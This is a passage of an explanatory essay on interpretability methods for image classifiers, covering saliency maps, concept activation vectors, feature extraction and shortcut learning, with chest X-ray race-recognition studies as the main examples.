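Another experiment divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square and training a new network gave an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing White patients from others. Training on one square alone gave these results:

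| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| **Middle** | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| **Bottom** | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The published study describes performance from a single square as almost identical to performance from the whole image in most cases, which is reasonable for the top row but somewhat overstates the results in the middle one. Still, the pattern resembles Model B, in which either the hitter or the glove is enough. No single square is necessary, and several are nearly sufficient on their own. A hospital marker in one corner can't be the whole explanation, because removing that corner makes almost no difference to performance.

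Filtering produced a similar result. Any image can be written as a sum of waves that run across the whole picture, with slow waves for broad shading and fast waves for fine detail. The researchers trained networks on X-rays with only the slow waves or only the fast ones. The networks could still recognise race in both cases, even when removing the slow waves left pictures that the radiologists couldn't identify as X-rays. In the earlier version of the study, networks still reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.66 on X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

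The patch and filter experiments used newly trained networks, so they show where information about race is available, but not which of it the original networks used. They do make it unlikely that the information is hidden in a single location. The Grad-CAM result doesn't show that every saliency method would fail. It also doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, because a map with no consistent hotspot may be right if the network uses the whole image.

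### A map of something that isn't anywhere

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, replaced each X-ray with the percentage of its pixels that had each shade of grey, which discards location and shape. From these percentages alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.772, well above chance but much lower than that of a network given the whole image.

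A simple model shows what a saliency map does with such a feature. Suppose the output is the average of some function $g$ over all $D$ pixels:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} g(x_i), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{g'(x_i)}{D}$$

Shuffling the pixels wouldn't change the output. The gradient at each pixel depends only on that pixel's shade, so the gradient map is a recoloured copy of the X-ray. If the model averages brightness, with $g(x_i) = x_i$, the gradient is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline then gives each pixel a score of $x_i/D$, which produces a dim copy of the X-ray with bright bones.

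The scores correctly show each pixel's share of the output, since bright pixels contribute more to the average. But a reader would probably conclude from them that the model recognises bones, when it would give the same answer if the bright pixels were scattered across the film.

Some of the shades may reflect the equipment more than the patient. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links race recognition to how staff take the images. Burns and colleagues found that predictions from the grey percentages got worse when both the X-ray tube's voltage and the exposure were held constant. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still recognise race from X-rays taken with a single type of equipment or at a single hospital.

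The cues may also differ between kinds of scan. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race through other characteristics that differ between the groups. So the label "race" may cover several features, some with a location in the image and some without.

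### Readable but perhaps unused

Researchers trained the networks in these experiments to predict race. A hospital is more likely to use a network that detects disease, and the worry is that it uses racial cues without anyone noticing. To examine this, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The resulting AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network's internal activity contained information about race.

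The disease predictions may not have depended on race, though. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe later work in which race could be read about as well from single-disease networks as from a network trained on ImageNet. They conclude that those disease networks had learned a racial shortcut only slightly, if at all.

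Their own experiment tried to make race less readable. They trained disease networks on full X-rays, on X-rays with everything outside the lungs masked, and on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the results were:

| Training images | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average gap between racial groups in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
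| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Masking made race hardest to read from the images but didn't reduce the gap in diagnostic performance. On images from the original hospital, none of the methods changed how readable race was by much. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which seems reasonable because it reduced accuracy only slightly. However, these figures are weak evidence that racial cues caused the gap.

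### Testing a named concept

If pixels are the wrong unit for such questions, one alternative is to score concepts, such as "striped", "blurred" or "leathery". The best-known method is TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, along with random images that mostly don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of one internal layer.
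3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction $v$ that points from the random images towards the concept is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of a class, measure how the class score $h$ would respond to a small step in that direction.
5. Report the fraction of images for which the response is positive.

If $a(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, the response in step 4 is

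$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

For instance, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ represent stripes in a layer with two neurons. If the gradients for three zebra photographs are $(1,0)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(2,1)$, the responses are 0.6, −0.1 and 2. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score for stripes is 2/3. The score does not depend on how large each response is.

TCAV could distinguish the shape network from the texture network, using images of elephant skin as the concept. It could also test a disease network for racial cues, even though nobody knows what they look like, using X-rays grouped by patients' reported race as the examples. But the classifier in step 3 can use any difference between the two sets. If staff had X-rayed one group more often with portable machines, the vector might represent the machine.

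*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) points out that TCAV needs a user-defined dataset, and that its score for a whole class discards the location of the evidence. The need for a dataset is the bigger obstacle to finding unexpected features, because people collect examples of hospital tags only if they have already thought of them. In the study with 200 users, TCAV helped only those who already knew about possible spurious features.

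### Letting the network supply the concepts

Other methods extract concepts from the network without a list. Fel and colleagues did this with a standard network trained on ImageNet. They looked for directions in its second-to-last layer that, combined in different amounts, would reproduce the layer's activity on any image. If the rows of a matrix $D$ contain these directions, the amounts for an image are

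$$z = \arg\min_{z\ge 0}\lVert a(x) - zD\rVert$$

They extracted 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons in the layer. Some responded to the colours of grass or sky, some to lines, and others to ears or curved shapes. One group responded to the blur of an out-of-focus background, and the method found it without anyone having to suggest blur as a concept. That is encouraging, because saliency maps were poor at marking a blurred background that a network used as a shortcut.

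Someone still has to look through the results. Fel and colleagues sorted the 10,000 features into 150 groups and picked 30 to examine closely. They chose groups that ranged from simple to complex, which suited their question, but a developer who did the same could leave out the group that contained the hospital tag.

Working out what a feature represents can be difficult too. A common approach is to look at the image patches where it is most active. Kim, Han and Kwak explain that this can fail in vision transformers, networks that mix information from distant parts of the image in their early layers, because a feature may be active at one position due to pixels somewhere else. They instead trace each feature back to the pixels that activated it. This gives the feature a visual label, but the label is itself a saliency map. If the feature responds to texture, a map of the textured area again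 won't show whether it responds to texture or shape.

Examining a network's internal features can reveal unexpected ones, as it did with tumour-fat contact. But the concept-extraction method ACE mostly failed to isolate the planted tag, stripe or blur. Kim, Han and Kwak report that their method has better fidelity and robustness than earlier ones, and they trace the concepts behind misclassified images. This helps in investigating a known mistake, but it doesn't show that someone would discover a shortcut that hadn't yet caused one.

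Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for extracting features, but they may duplicate a feature, split it into several parts, or find different features when retrained from another random start (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A developer who doesn't see a tag among the features therefore can't be sure that the network ignores it.

*RoentMod*, the clearest recent success in finding shortcuts, starts with named concepts. It uses an image generator to add a chosen medical finding to a real chest X-ray while preserving the rest of the image. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic. The edits showed that networks trained to detect several diseases used signs of one disease as a shortcut to detecting another. Training with edited images removed the shortcut. Unlike a removal test, this method adds a feature and avoids grey boxes, but the user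 has to choose which finding to add.

### What pixel maps still offer

Many real shortcuts do have a location in the image, such as a watermark, a hospital tag or a photographer's name. For these, knowing where to look may be enough for a person to recognise the feature. A pixel map doesn't need a list of concepts or a collection of examples, and a gradient map takes little compute. It makes sense to try a pixel map before extracting thousands of internal features.

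Maps have also helped researchers study how networks recognise race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* used Grad-CAM on networks that predicted race from magnetic resonance scans of the heart. The maps mostly highlighted fat under the skin and imaging artefacts. The networks still predicted race accurately when the researchers removed the heart from the scans, but accuracy fell when they cropped the scans tightly around the heart. These experiments supported what the maps suggested, but they don't show whether the networks responded to the amount of fat, its brightness or its texture.

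Unlike in the chest X-rays, most of the useful information was outside one organ. A developer can't know in advance which situation she is in. If the maps of many images highlight the same place, she can test that place. If they don't, the network may be using a feature spread across the image, or the maps may be bad. She could then test whether the prediction holds when she changes the whole image, such as by blurring it or altering its brightness.

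### Which concepts are important?

Changing the unit from pixels to concepts doesn't settle what "important" means. TCAV measures how the output responds to a small change. One could instead measure a concept's share of the output, or whether it carries information about the true label. These measures can disagree just as they do for pixels:

| Situation | Response to a small change | Share of the output | Information about the label |
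|---|---|---|---|
| The network represents the concept but doesn't use it, and the concept is correlated with the label | None | None | Yes |
| Either of two informative concepts is enough, and both are present | None | Half each | Yes |
| The concept is useful only for removing noise from another | Yes | Usually some | No |

The second row is Model B again. If either a watermark or a cat's face is enough for the network's prediction, TCAV would give the watermark a score of zero when both are fully present.

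Calculating each concept's share requires a baseline, which may be even harder to choose for concepts than for pixels. A photograph can lack a watermark, but it always has some level of sharpness and brightness. Setting brightness to zero produces a black image, and setting sharpness to zero produces a uniform blur, so both baselines are unusual images.

Even saying that a network "contains" information about a concept leaves a choice. Fel and colleagues use a measure of information that depends on what the person or program reading it can compute:

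$$I_V(x\to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z\mid x)$$

Here $H_V(z)$ is the uncertainty about a feature $z$ for a reader limited to the calculations in $V$, and $H_V(z\mid x)$ is the uncertainty left after the reader sees $x$. For example, an encrypted photograph contains everything the original did, but a reader without the key can learn little from it. Likewise, a powerful classifier attached to a disease network might be able to read race from it when a simpler one can't.

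The extraction method also affects the scores. If it produces two features with the same direction $d$, in amounts $z_1$ and $z_2$, together they contribute $(z_1+z_2)d$ to the layer's activity. Only their sum affects the fit, so amounts of 3 and 0 fit exactly as well as 1.5 and 1.5. A feature's share of the output could therefore halve without any change in the network, and removing one copy could make the feature look half as important as it is.

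Kim, Han and Kwak had to make the same choice when they measured how concepts in one layer affect concepts in a later one. They tested several attribution methods by inserting and deleting concepts and chose Integrated Gradients as the most faithful. Integrated Gradients divides up shares, but they selected it for how well it predicted the effects of removal, which is reasonable only if the user wants to know those effects.
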